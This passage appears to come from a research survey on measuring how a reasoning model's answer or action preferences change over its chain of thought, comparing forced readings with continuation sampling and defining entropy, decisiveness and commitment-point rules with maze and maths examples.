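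Wang and Zhu tested the effect of wording by trying five suffixes on 100 maths problems. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, forced accuracy at the 10% cut ranged from 5% to 41% depending on the suffix, while 80% of continuations were correct. Wording had a much smaller effect when Ballon and colleagues compared two suffixes on multiple-choice questions. Part of the difference may be that both of their suffixes closed the reasoning section first, while Wang and Zhu's main suffix, as printed, has no closing marker, so the model has to answer in the middle of its reasoning.

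Wang and Zhu also use the gap in accuracy as a lower bound on the total variation distance between the forced and continued distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds because "the answer is correct" is one such event. It would hold for any two distributions, so it measures the effect of forcing without explaining it. The wrong answers are more informative. Among 208 problems where continuations succeeded and forcing failed, they classified 30% of the forced answers as intermediate results and 11% as errors of sign or counting. The other 59% were outputs of one or two characters, which could be almost any kind of guess.

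How serious the objection is depends on the use. It is strongest when someone uses a forced reading to describe the original run, in which nobody stopped the model. It matters less if a system will stop the model at the cut, because its designer then needs to know the effect of stopping. Scalena and colleagues prefer truncation to rewriting parts of the reasoning because truncation leaves the prefix as the model wrote it, whereas a rewritten trace can have effects that are hard to interpret.

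### Which sentence changed the outcome?

The two methods also give different results for which parts of a trace matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. At each sentence, they collected 100 forced answers and 100 continuations, and measured how much the sentence's presence changed the distribution.

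Sentences that carried out calculations changed forced answers the most, while sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more for continuations. A plan can make a later calculation almost certain, so the continuation distribution changes when the model writes the plan, whereas the forced answer changes only when the result appears.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. At first the model is on course to answer 20, counting four digits for each 6. In sentence 13, it starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations jumps at that sentence. Forced answering doesn't detect the jump, because the model has only begun the conversion and has no new result yet.

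To isolate a sentence's effect, Bogdan and colleagues compared continuations that kept it with continuations in which the model replaced it with a different one. They discarded replacements with nearly the same meaning, since these would hide the effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that the removed idea still often comes back later in the continuation, so a sentence can contain an essential idea and seem unimportant when researchers resample from that point.

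Even a sentence may be too coarse a unit. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with another likely one can change the outcome of the text that follows. If so, the final choice depends partly on which token is randomly sampled, and even a perfect measurement before that point could give only the probability of each choice.

### Cost and choice of method

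Continuation sampling takes far more compute. For a trace of 480 tokens, the protocol of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues needs 31 prefixes and 496 continuations. If the continuations average half the length of the trace, that is about 119,000 tokens, or 250 times as many as in the trace itself. Doubling the length of the trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens to generate, because there are twice as many prefixes and the continuations are twice as long.

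In the maze, sampling 16 continuations from each prefix would require generating around 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 98,310 forward passes for the forced readings. *Reasoning Theater* says thorough resampling may take too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long traces. A practical compromise is to take forced readings at every cut and sample continuations at only a few.

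Forced readings can help answer questions about when to stop reasoning, such as whether the model has reasoned enough to pick a good move. Continuation sampling is more useful for predicting what the model will do, such as whether an agent is likely to take a harmful action that a monitor should block. It also makes long tool calls easier to handle, because the model writes the call itself and the experimenter doesn't have to list candidates.

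No study appears to compare forced readings with continuation samples for actions, but part of the necessary data already exists. The maze used by Okcu and colleagues has 142 valid states, and the same state always produces the same prompt. Their 1,276 decisions therefore average about nine or more per visited state. The final moves from one state are continuation samples from the same empty prefix, so researchers could compare them with the forced reading at that prefix without running the model again.

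## Measures of confidence and change

A series of readings is a table of probabilities, with a row for each cut and a column for each action. Researchers summarise it by measuring how concentrated each reading is and how much the readings change along the trace. The same formulas work for forced readings and for continuation sampling. The examples below use an invented decision in the maze, in which the model eventually moves UP.

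| Reading | RIGHT | UP | LEFT | DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 (empty prefix) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| k1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| k2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| k4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| k5 (complete trace) | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### How concentrated a reading is

Let $p_k(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ at reading $k$, and let $a^*$ be the eventual action. The probability of the eventual action is $p_k(a^*)$, which is the UP column here. The probability of the preferred action is the largest number in the row, $\max_a p_k(a)$. The margin is the preferred action's lead over the runner-up:

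$$m_k = \max_a p_k(a) - \text{second-largest } p_k(a)$$

Shannon entropy takes the whole row into account:

$$H(p_k) = -\sum_a p_k(a)\,\log_2 p_k(a)$$

With four actions, entropy is 0 bits when one action has all the probability and 2 bits when each has 0.25. Decisiveness turns this into a scale from 0 to 1, where $n$ is the number of actions:

$$D_k = 1 - \frac{H(p_k)}{\log_2 n}$$

At k0, the four terms of the entropy are 0.44, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.33 bits. They add up to 1.57 bits, so decisiveness is 1 − 1.57/2, or about 0.21.

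The effective number of options is $2^{H(p_k)}$, or $e^{H(p_k)}$ if the entropy uses natural logarithms. It equals 4 when the probability is split evenly between four actions, and 1 when a single action has all of it.

| Reading | Eventual action | Preferred action | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Decisiveness | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 | 0.10 | RIGHT, 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.21 | 2.97 |
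| k1 | 0.40 | UP, 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 3.49 |
| k2 | 0.40 | RIGHT, 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 3.02 |
| k3 | 0.55 | UP, 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 2.71 |
| k4 | 0.70 | UP, 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| k5 | 0.95 | UP, 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

The measures often give different results. Between k0 and k1, UP becomes the top action for the first time, but decisiveness falls by half. Between k1 and k2, UP stays at 0.40, while RIGHT gains 0.10 from LEFT and DOWN and overtakes UP. A graph of only the eventual action would be flat between k1 and k2 and would not show this switch.

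Decisiveness can also be high when the model is undecided between two moves. If RIGHT and UP each had a probability of 0.5, decisiveness would be 0.50, higher than at k4, where UP leads by a margin of 0.50. Ruling out two moves lowers entropy a lot, even if the other two are equally likely. The margin would be zero, which shows the tie.

*Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2024) measured entropy over a fixed set of answers, such as five letters or yes and no. With only 50 questions per task, it found that entropy at the answer was lower when the model had first written out its reasoning. It compared entropy with and without reasoning only at the answer.

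Okcu and colleagues track the eventual action's probability and decisiveness through the maze traces. From the first tenth of the trace to the final quarter, average probability rises from 0.35 to 0.92 and average decisiveness from 0.34 to 0.91. The late averages must combine many readings close to certainty with a minority in which the eventual action had much lower probability, because a single reading with 0.92 on one move has a decisiveness of at most 0.80. Other moves must often have led in the early readings. If the eventual action had led every time, an average probability of 0.35 would have limited average decisiveness to about 0.24, not 0.34.

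### How much the readings change

The total variation between two consecutive readings is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$J_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)\right|$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. From k0 to k1, RIGHT loses 0.25 and LEFT loses 0.05, all of it to UP, so the total variation is 0.30. For the next four changes, it is 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25.

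Path length, $V = \sum_k J_k$, adds these up and comes to 0.95. Directness compares it with the distance between the first and last readings:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_K)}{V} = \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.89$$

Directness is 1 if no action's probability reverses direction. It is lower here because the probability of RIGHT falls, recovers at k2 and falls again. If no probability changes, the path length is zero and directness is undefined.

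Both measures depend on where the cuts are. Without k2, the path length would be 0.85, directness would be exactly 1, and there would be one preference switch instead of three. To account for this, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues space their cuts evenly and divide path length and switches by the number of transitions. The maze cuts were further apart in long traces, so raw path lengths from short and long traces would not be comparable.

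Sampling noise can make a preference appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5 throughout a trace. With 16 continuations per cut, the measured total variation between neighbouring cuts would average 0.14. Over 30 transitions, this would add up to a path length of about 4.2, when the true value is zero. Forced readings taken from logits don't have this sampling noise.

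### What entropy can't distinguish

Swapping the probabilities of RIGHT and UP at k2 gives 0.40 for RIGHT and 0.45 for UP. The entropy is still 1.60 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which action has which probability. But UP now leads from k1 onwards, so the series has one preference switch instead of three. The final reading is also unchanged, so the entropy curve and the eventual action are not enough to tell the two histories apart.

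Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state that the full series of distributions determines both the final leading answer and the entropy at every cut, but that neither of these determines the series. The full series therefore contains strictly more information than either summary. For the final answer, they compare a trace that stays at (0.9, 0.1) with one that moves from (0.1, 0.9) through (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1). Both end with the same leader, but the preference changes only in the second. For entropy, a trace that stays at (0.9, 0.1) has the same value at every cut as one that stays at (0.1, 0.9), although their leading answers differ.

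They also checked whether this happens in real traces. They paired traces in which different models answered the same question, stretched each entropy curve to the same length, and compared the curves at 101 points. Even pairs with similar curves could differ in which answer was leading and whether that answer was correct. Two different models can easily produce such a pair, since one can be confidently right while the other is confidently wrong, and both will have low entropy throughout. The comparison confirms that entropy alone is not enough to identify the leading answer, but it doesn't show how often a single model's traces differ in this way.

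### Profiles of a trace

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues combine several measures into a profile with four parts:

- **Exploration** is the effective number of options, averaged over the trace. In the maze example it is 2.64.
- **Revision** counts how often the leading answer changes and how often a former leader returns. The example has three changes and two returns.
- **Motion** consists of path length, directness and a measure of how evenly the movement is spread over time, $V^2 / (K \sum_k J_k^2)$, where $K$ is the number of transitions. This last measure is 1 if every transition is the same size and $1/K$ if all the movement happens at once. In the example it is 0.87.
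- **Commitment** is the point after which one answer stays above a chosen probability, which depends on the rule discussed in the next section.

Ties can inflate the count of changes. The researchers record the set of leading answers, so if UP leads, then ties with RIGHT, then leads again, the count goes up by two even though UP never fell behind. With only 16 continuations per cut, ties are common.

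Across the sixteen models and four benchmarks, every measure varied more between traces from the same model on the same benchmark than between models or between benchmarks. Changes of leader per transition had a standard deviation of 0.27 within one model and benchmark, 0.16 between models and 0.08 between benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that the measures capture real differences between traces, though sampling noise would also add to the variation within a model.

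They then compared the most accurate quarter of the model–benchmark pairs and the quarter with the shortest traces. The accurate group considered fewer options, changed its leading option less often and shifted its preferences less per transition. The short group did the opposite, and the researchers took this as evidence that accuracy and efficiency favour different profiles. However, the short group answered only 18.6% of questions correctly, compared with 78.8% for the accurate group, so its profile may just describe models that were failing. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with narrower and steadier profiles and with higher accuracy in six matched pairs of models.

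### Sorting by outcome

Researchers can calculate the probability of the eventual action only once they know what the model did. As the previous section explained, a graph of it then tends to rise because it always follows the winner. The size of this effect is easy to work out for continuation sampling. Suppose k0 is such an estimate, and the model is certain by the end. RIGHT then wins 60% of the time, and in those cases the graph starts at 0.60. UP wins 10% of the time, and the graph starts at 0.10. The average starting point is

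$$\sum_a p_0(a)^2 = 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.42$$

The average graph therefore climbs from 0.42 to 1, although nobody could have predicted at the start which way any action's probability would move.

Splitting the maze results by eventual action has the same effect. Decisions that end in DOWN start with low readings for that move, and those readings must rise a long way because the researchers grouped the decisions by how they ended. Decisiveness is calculated without using the eventual action, so its rise from 0.34 to 0.91 is better evidence that the readings became more concentrated.

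A test for predictable change should use only information available at the time of the reading. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this by checking whether a model's earlier belief predicts the direction of its next update. The updates were consistently predictable, which the paper interprets as a tendency to reinforce the initial belief.

The same problem affects estimates of how stable a confident choice is. Okcu and colleagues report that in the maze, the preferred action still changed later in 8.9% of cases where the eventual action had a probability above 0.9. During live monitoring, the eventual action is not yet known, so the estimate must also include any readings in which another action is above 0.9. The preferred action must change after each of those readings, so the overall risk of a later change is at least 8.9%, and higher if any such readings occur.

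### Confidence and correctness

A high probability means that the model's choice is concentrated on one option, which may be wrong. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of choices made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, which *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes as the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin. Weighting the bins by size gives

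$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is one bin and $N$ is the total number of answers. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are correct, the gaps are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.10.

The available evidence on calibration concerns answers rather than actions, and most of it suggests that reasoning raises confidence more than it should. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models not specially trained to reason on MMLU, once answering immediately and once after writing at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model. The rise was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, though right answers started higher and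 so had less room to rise. The calibration error increased in five of the seven models, from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B for example, and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The most useful comparison is limited to questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy is then identical, so only a change in confidence can change the error. The error increased in all seven models, for example from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

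One cause is that the model reads its own conclusion before it answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed this in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers had it reason and answer repeatedly, keeping all its earlier text in the conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer was already close to 1. The same effect can occur in a forced reading late in a trace, since the prefix may already contain the conclusion.

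Confidence can also grow much faster than accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer for two-thirds of forecasting questions, but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those used in training. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) forced answers at points throughout reasoning traces on maths and science problems, and found that average confidence rose even in traces that ended wrong. Early confidence distinguished right traces from wrong ones better than late confidence did.

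*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) took forced answers from 480 traces on competition maths problems. More confident answers were more often correct, but confidence was more closely related to whether the answer matched the model's final one. This suggests that confidence is a better guide to whether the model will change its answer than to whether the answer is right. The researchers say they don't treat confidence as a calibrated probability of being correct.

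Not every result points to overconfidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on tasks with several valid solutions, models with longer reasoning were less confident and better calibrated, especially as the tasks became harder. Early confidence is hard to interpret. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found that correct traces often become confident early, while *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found more logical flaws in traces that became confident early than in those where confidence built up gradually. Difficulty may explain both results, since a model can be quickly and rightly confident on an easy problem but needs more reasoning on a hard one.

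For actions, the closest figure comes from the maze, where the preferred action was one of the planner's optimal moves at 76.7% of prefixes. This figure combines confident and hesitant readings, so it doesn't measure calibration. Calibration is also harder to measure when several moves are equally good. If RIGHT and UP were both optimal at k1, the preferred action would be correct but have a probability of only 0.40, so the model would look underconfident. The total probability of the optimal moves, 0.75, is fairer to compare with how often the model would choose an optimal move.

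## When the choice settles

The commitment point is the prefix from which a choice counts as settled. Researchers locate it with four rules, which can place it at widely different prefixes in the same trace. In the invented maze decision from the previous section, the preferred actions at the six readings are, in order, RIGHT, UP, RIGHT, UP, UP and UP. The probabilities of UP, the eventual action, are 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95.

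| Rule | The choice settles at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First match | the first reading in which the preferred action is the eventual action | k1 |
| Last switch | the first reading after which the preferred action never changes | k3 |
| Lasting threshold | the first reading from which one action stays above a set probability, here 0.8 | k5 |
| Largest jump, eventual action | the reading where the eventual action's probability rises most | k1 |
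| Largest jump, preferred action | the reading where the highest probability rises most | k5 |

If the last reading agrees with the eventual action, the first match comes no later than the last switch, and the last switch comes no later than the lasting threshold. The preferred action becomes the eventual one for good at the last switch, so the first match must have happened by then. An action that stays above 0.8 also stays in the lead, as it would with any threshold of 0.5 or more, so no switch can happen after the lasting threshold is reached. On the same traces, a study that uses the first match will therefore report at least as much reasoning after the choice has settled as a study that uses a lasting threshold.

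The largest jump can occur at any point in the reasoning, and the rule doesn't require the preference to stay the same afterwards. In the example, RIGHT leads again at k2, immediately after UP's largest jump.

Where the largest jump falls also depends on which probability is tracked. Scalena and colleagues, who use this rule, define a step's confidence in one place as the highest probability in the reading and in another as the probability of the final answer's first token. If a model switches from one answer at 0.9 to its final answer, also at 0.9, the highest probability stays the same, but the final answer's probability rises from 0.1 or less to 0.9.

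### Moves in the maze

Okcu and colleagues use the last switch. With $\hat{a}_k$ as the preferred action at reading $k$, the commitment point is

$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}$$

The median decision settles 0.49 of the way through its trace. The model then writes a median of 524 more tokens. The mean is 887 because the model writes far more after some decisions settle. If the text contains a clear conclusion, it almost always comes after the decision settles.

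If the eventual action's probability must stay above 0.8, the median settling point is 0.65 of the way through the trace, about a sixth of the trace later than if the action only has to stay in the lead. So in many decisions, the leading action stops changing well before its probability stays above 0.8. This fits the steady rise in the eventual action's average probability described in the previous section.

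Short traces settle relatively early. The median last switch comes 0.32 of the way through the trace in the shortest quarter of traces, and 0.60 in the longest quarter. The tail after the last switch is also longer in tokens in long traces, so the model does not seem to add a fixed amount of checking after every choice. Traces in the longest quarter have at least 2,605 tokens, so half of them continue for more than 1,000 tokens after the last switch, while traces in the shortest quarter have at most 642 tokens in total. Long traces therefore seem to contain both a longer search and a longer tail.

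The cuts limit how precisely anyone can locate the last switch. Okcu and colleagues treat the measured position as an upper estimate, because the change happened somewhere between two cuts. But if the cuts missed a brief change further on, the true last switch came later than the measured one.

### Answers to questions

Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions came from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition maths), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA Diamond. The team sampled 16 traces per question from gpt-oss-20b and eight from each of the other two models.

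They kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly helped. They dropped a trace if the model already answered correctly before any reasoning, or if the complete reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by less than 0.5. These filters also remove most of the traces that end in a wrong answer.

In the remaining traces, the average position of the largest jump depended mainly on the model. Depending on the question set, it was 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the size of the second-largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). Scalena and colleagues conclude that a single sentence usually takes the model from having no settled guess to its final answer.

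Datta and colleagues use the last switch, as in the maze. Their tests include gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, and the table shows its results at medium reasoning effort.

| Task | Same choice at every cut | Reasoning after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers | 8.0% | 25.4% |
| Multiple choice | 50.3% | 35.7% |
| Search queries | 88.4% | 15.5% |
| Tool selection | 93.0% | 49.6% |

The right-hand column must leave out traces that never switch, because counting all their reasoning as coming after the choice would put the figure for tool selection above 90%. This makes the column hard to compare with the maze, where a decision that never switches counts as settled at the empty prefix. If the never-switching traces are counted the same way, the average settling point is about 4% of the trace for tool selection, 32% for multiple choice and 69% for numeric answers. The maze's median of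 49% falls between the last two. So under the same rule, the same model's choice can settle almost immediately for one kind of action and only halfway through for another.

In all four tasks, a larger share of the reasoning came after the last switch when reasoning effort was high. For numeric answers, the share was 39.5% instead of 25.4%. Some of the extra reasoning therefore came after the choice had stopped changing.

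Their best-known figures are for another model, Qwen3-4B. Its answer changes in only 32% of queries, and it writes an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures appear to come from smoothed series. Without smoothing, the averages are 37–43% of queries and 500–550 tokens, depending on how the tasks are weighted.

Smoothing here means accepting a new answer only after it has appeared at a set number of consecutive cuts. If the maze example required two cuts in a row, UP would count as the new choice from k4, and there would be one switch instead of three. This removes brief changes, but it also delays every real switch and misses any too close to the end. A smoothed series can therefore end on an answer that the model didn't give. This matters most in short traces. For gpt-oss-20b's search queries, where the traces that switched seem to have had only around 60 tokens, smoothing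 raised the share with no switch from 88.4% to 99.6%.

On harder questions, smoothing can change the conclusion. Datta and colleagues report that on three difficult question sets, 32–67% of the reasoning comes after the last switch, which again matches their smoothed results. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, 33% of the reasoning came after the last switch with smoothing but only 16% without it, so the last switch came late in the unsmoothed results.

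In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) count the tokens that come after a model's answer first matches its final one. These tokens made up 41–52% of the reasoning in five reasoning models. A model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it later, so the share after its last switch may be smaller. Min and colleagues also warn that a model may be confident in a trial answer, or repeat it, while still exploring or correcting itself.

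### A sharp step or a gradual change?

Scalena and colleagues describe a sharp transition in the model's preference, often within one sentence, while Okcu and colleagues describe the preference as stabilising gradually. Both studied gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0.7, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement, but their experiments differ in at least five ways.

| Difference | Sharp transition (Scalena and colleagues) | Gradual change (Okcu and colleagues) | Tested? |
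|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths, logic and science questions | Moves in one maze | Partly |
| Traces | Only those where reasoning clearly helped | All 1,276 decisions | No |
| Options | Mostly open-ended answers | Four moves, sometimes equally good | No |
| Rule | Largest jump | Last switch | No |
| Averaging | Compares jumps within each trace | Averages over many decisions | No |

Both studies measured in steps of roughly a sentence, so the spacing of the cuts is probably not another difference between them. The maze cuts were about 24 tokens apart on average, and a sentence in those traces has about 15 tokens.

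The results for gpt-oss-20b in the previous table show that the task affects when a choice settles. The task may also affect how sharply it settles. A maths answer may be almost impossible to guess until the model writes the last line of the calculation, and then become nearly certain. A move in the maze comes from comparing routes, and each part of the comparison can change the model's preference a little. The results don't show whether sharpness differs in this way, because they record only which option was chosen. Scalena and colleagues caution that in agentic tasks a boundary like theirs may look quite different or not exist.

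Their filter keeps only traces with a substantial rise, and many maze decisions could not pass it. When the model ends up moving RIGHT, that move already has an average probability of 0.66 at the empty prefix, so it can rise by only 0.34 on average. No one has reported applying the same filter to the maze, though it would be easy and would probably remove most decisions that end in RIGHT.

With four moves to choose from, an even split gives each one 0.25, and some move always leads. An open-ended answer can start near zero, which leaves more room for one large jump. In the maze, the preference can also switch back and forth between two equally good moves without any change in the plan, which can make the last switch come later. Counting all the optimal moves as one option would show how much this matters.

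Both descriptions could be true of the same trace. The preferred action might change several times while the probabilities are close together, then one sentence might put a single action far ahead, where it stays. The largest jump would show a sharp transition, and the record of switches would show a long unsettled period before it.

Sudden changes at different times look gradual when averaged. Suppose four decisions each jump from 0.25 to 1, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the trace. Their average rises from 0.25 through 0.44, 0.63 and 0.81 to 1, although no decision was ever between 0.25 and 1. The smooth average curves from the maze therefore can't show that individual decisions change gradually.

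Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The median is 0.49 for the last switch and 0.65 for the point after which the eventual move stays above 0.8. If each maze decision settled in one step to near certainty, both would fall on the same reading and the medians would match. So in many decisions, the eventual move must have taken the lead for good and then either climbed in stages or dropped back below 0.8 for a while.

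Some of the evidence for a sharp transition is also weaker than it looks. Scalena and colleagues align their traces at the largest jump and show that the final answer's probability rises steeply there. Because they chose that point for its rise, the traces would show one even if the probabilities moved at random. They also show that readings cluster near the starting and final levels of confidence, so traces spend little time in between, but a quick rise over three or four sentences would produce much the same clustering. The ratio of 4.6 is better evidence because it compares jumps within each trace.

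Probabilities can also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose an answer has a single rival, and the difference between their logits rises in steps of 4, from −6 to −2, 2 and 6. The answer's probability then goes from 0.002 to 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, so the middle jump is 6.5 times as large as either of the others. A sentence of reasoning that seems to settle the choice by itself may have contributed no more than the sentences before and after it. Plotting logit differences as well as probabilities would help to distinguish a steady change from a sudden one.

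The most direct test would be to calculate the ratio of the largest jump to the second-largest for each maze decision, with and without the filter. Okcu and colleagues already have the readings needed to do this.

### How early is earlier than chance?

Every series of readings that changes at all has a last switch, so finding one doesn't show that the model made up its mind. Suppose the preferred action kept changing at a constant rate of 1.9% per reading, with no tendency to settle. The median stretch after the last switch would be

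$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - 0.019)} \approx 36$$

readings. The average maze decision has 77 readings, so this process would appear to settle just past the middle of the trace.

A fair baseline for the position of the last switch has to use the actual number of switches. If $s$ switches fall at random points in a trace, the chance that all of them come before a fraction $x of the trace is $x^s$, and the median position of the last one is $2^{-1/s}$. This median is 0.50 for one switch, 0.71 for two and 0.89 for six.

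Okcu and colleagues give no baseline for the timing of the last switch, so it is unclear whether the observed median of 0.49 is earlier than chance. Maze decisions have about six switches on average, and if most had close to six, 0.49 would be far earlier than chance. But the same average could come from a few decisions with dozens of switches and many with only one or two, which would put the chance median much closer to 0.5. They could calculate a baseline by shuffling the times of the switches within each decision and finding the last switch again.

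The drop in the rate of switching is stronger evidence. In the first tenth of the trace, the preferred action changes at the next reading 13.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% in the final tenth. If switches fell at random points, this rate would be about the same throughout. The preferences in the maze therefore become more stable, even if the exact position of the last switch means little for a single decision.

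The model's written reasoning also provides some support. Okcu and colleagues compared the text before and after the last switch, then repeated the comparison with substitute positions drawn from traces of similar length. After the real switch, the model described the grid less often and worked on the solution more often, and both changes were larger than at the substitute positions.

A baseline matters even more for first matches. If a model picked one of four moves at random at every reading, the first match would come at the fourth reading on average, or about 5% of the way through an average maze decision. A first match is more informative for open-ended numeric answers, because a lucky guess is less likely.

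The last switch has the opposite weakness. One brief change late in the trace can move it almost to the end, so it is a poor rule for small samples. In the earlier example of continuation sampling, noise alone put the less likely of two options ahead in 14% of readings. Ignoring ties, the last such reading would typically come about five readings before the end of the trace, even though the true probabilities never changed. Forced answers sampled at each cut have the same problem. Datta and colleagues sampled their search queries this way, so those choices may have appeared to settle later than they did.

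### Choices the prompt already favours

Early settling may also have little to do with the reasoning. In the maze, the median last switch comes earliest of the four moves for decisions that end in RIGHT, at 0.39 of the trace, and latest for those that end in DOWN, at 0.61. RIGHT also has the biggest lead at the empty prefix. A move that starts ahead can settle early because nothing in the reasoning displaces it, while a move that starts behind needs at least one switch to win.

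The overall median of 0.49 therefore partly reflects how often the route happens to lead right. The median might change in a mirrored maze, even if the model reasoned in the same way. Comparing decisions with similar readings at the empty prefix would reduce this effect. Reporting separately how many decisions never switch, as Datta and colleagues do, would also help, because those choices may not have depended on the reasoning at all.

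Reasoning could strengthen the model's preference for a move that leads from the start, for example by raising its probability from 0.40 to 0.95. If settling means the last change in the leading move, this choice would settle at the empty prefix, before any reasoning. It would settle later if settling means the point after which the move's probability stays above some threshold higher than 0.40.

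### Only known afterwards

None of the four rules can identify the commitment point while the model is still reasoning. The first-match rule requires knowing which action the model eventually takes. The last-switch and lasting-threshold rules depend on every later reading, and the largest-jump rule can't be applied early because a larger jump might still come. Even in the last tenth of a maze trace, which has about eight readings, the preference switches at a rate of 1.9% per reading, or roughly one switch for every seven decisions.

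A live system can only predict that a choice has settled. It might wait for the same answer several times in a row, as in the smoothing above, or for a high probability. Either sign can be wrong. In the maze, the preferred action sometimes changed even after the probability of the eventual action had passed 0.9. Agreement between consecutive answers can be especially misleading. When Min and colleagues tested an existing method that stops reasoning when consecutive answers agree, the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Many of those answers had stopped changing for a few steps without settling.

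## What happens when the preferred action changes

The model's preferred action in the maze switches about six times in an average decision, most often early in the trace. Okcu and colleagues examined 682 switches from 46 decisions, taking a reading after every sentence. In 161 of the switches, the preferred action went from one of the planner's optimal moves to a suboptimal move, and in 182 it went the other way. The other 339, about half, replaced one optimal move with another or one suboptimal move with another.

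These decisions had about 15 switches each, compared with an overall average of six. They may have been harder than most, or the more closely spaced readings may have picked up brief reversals that wider spacing misses.

Improvements and deteriorations alternate within a decision, because a preference that has switched to a suboptimal move must switch to an optimal one before it can deteriorate again. Their totals can therefore differ by at most one per decision. If the readings cover each trace from start to finish, the 21 more improvements than deteriorations mean that 21 more decisions ended on an optimal move than began on one. Reasoning helped overall, even though 47% of the switches that affected quality made the move worse.

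### Does a switch follow a corrected belief?

The preferred action might change because the model has corrected a mistake about the agent's surroundings. For example, it might overlook a wall above the agent and favour UP, then notice the wall and favour RIGHT.

To test this, Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions at each of 7,084 prefixes from the same 46 decisions. Four were about whether the next cell to the left, right, above or below was a wall. The other two were about whether the agent had the key and whether any door was open. They asked each question in a separate run, giving the model the grid, the key status and the reasoning so far. They took the most probable of three replies (yes, no and unknown) as the model's report. The correct replies stay the same throughout a decision because the agent doesn't move until the reasoning ends.

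| Type of switch | Switches | At least one report became right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal to suboptimal | 161 | 6 (3.7%) |
| Suboptimal to optimal | 182 | 3 (1.6%) |
| No change in optimality | 339 | 5 (1.5%) |
| All | 682 | 14 (2.1%) |

So in nearly 98% of switches, the model's reports were just as accurate as they had been one sentence earlier. Okcu and colleagues give no comparable rate for sentences without a switch, so the 2.1% rate of change could be higher or lower than usual. Corrected reports can still explain very few of the switches.

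In 66 of the 161 deteriorations, all six reports stayed correct, so the model can start to favour a worse move without any error in these reports. The other 95 cases don't show that false beliefs caused the deterioration. About 17% of all reports were wrong, an average of about one per set of six, so at least one is commonly wrong at any point.

The model's reports became slightly more certain once the choice had settled. For the 45 decisions with reports before and after the commitment point (by the last-switch rule), the mean entropy of the reports fell from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, where the maximum for three possible replies is 1.58 bits. The 95% interval for the fall was 0.009 to 0.105 bits. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 83.0%. The comparison doesn't adjust for position in the trace, so the model may simply become more certain as it writes more.

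### What the six questions leave out

The questions cover only a small part of what the model needs to know. The walls next to the agent rule out some moves, but they don't determine whether the route to the key is shorter through the cell above or the cell to the right. A model could answer all six questions correctly and still miscount a route. The question about the key is nearly trivial, because the prompt already contains the answer.

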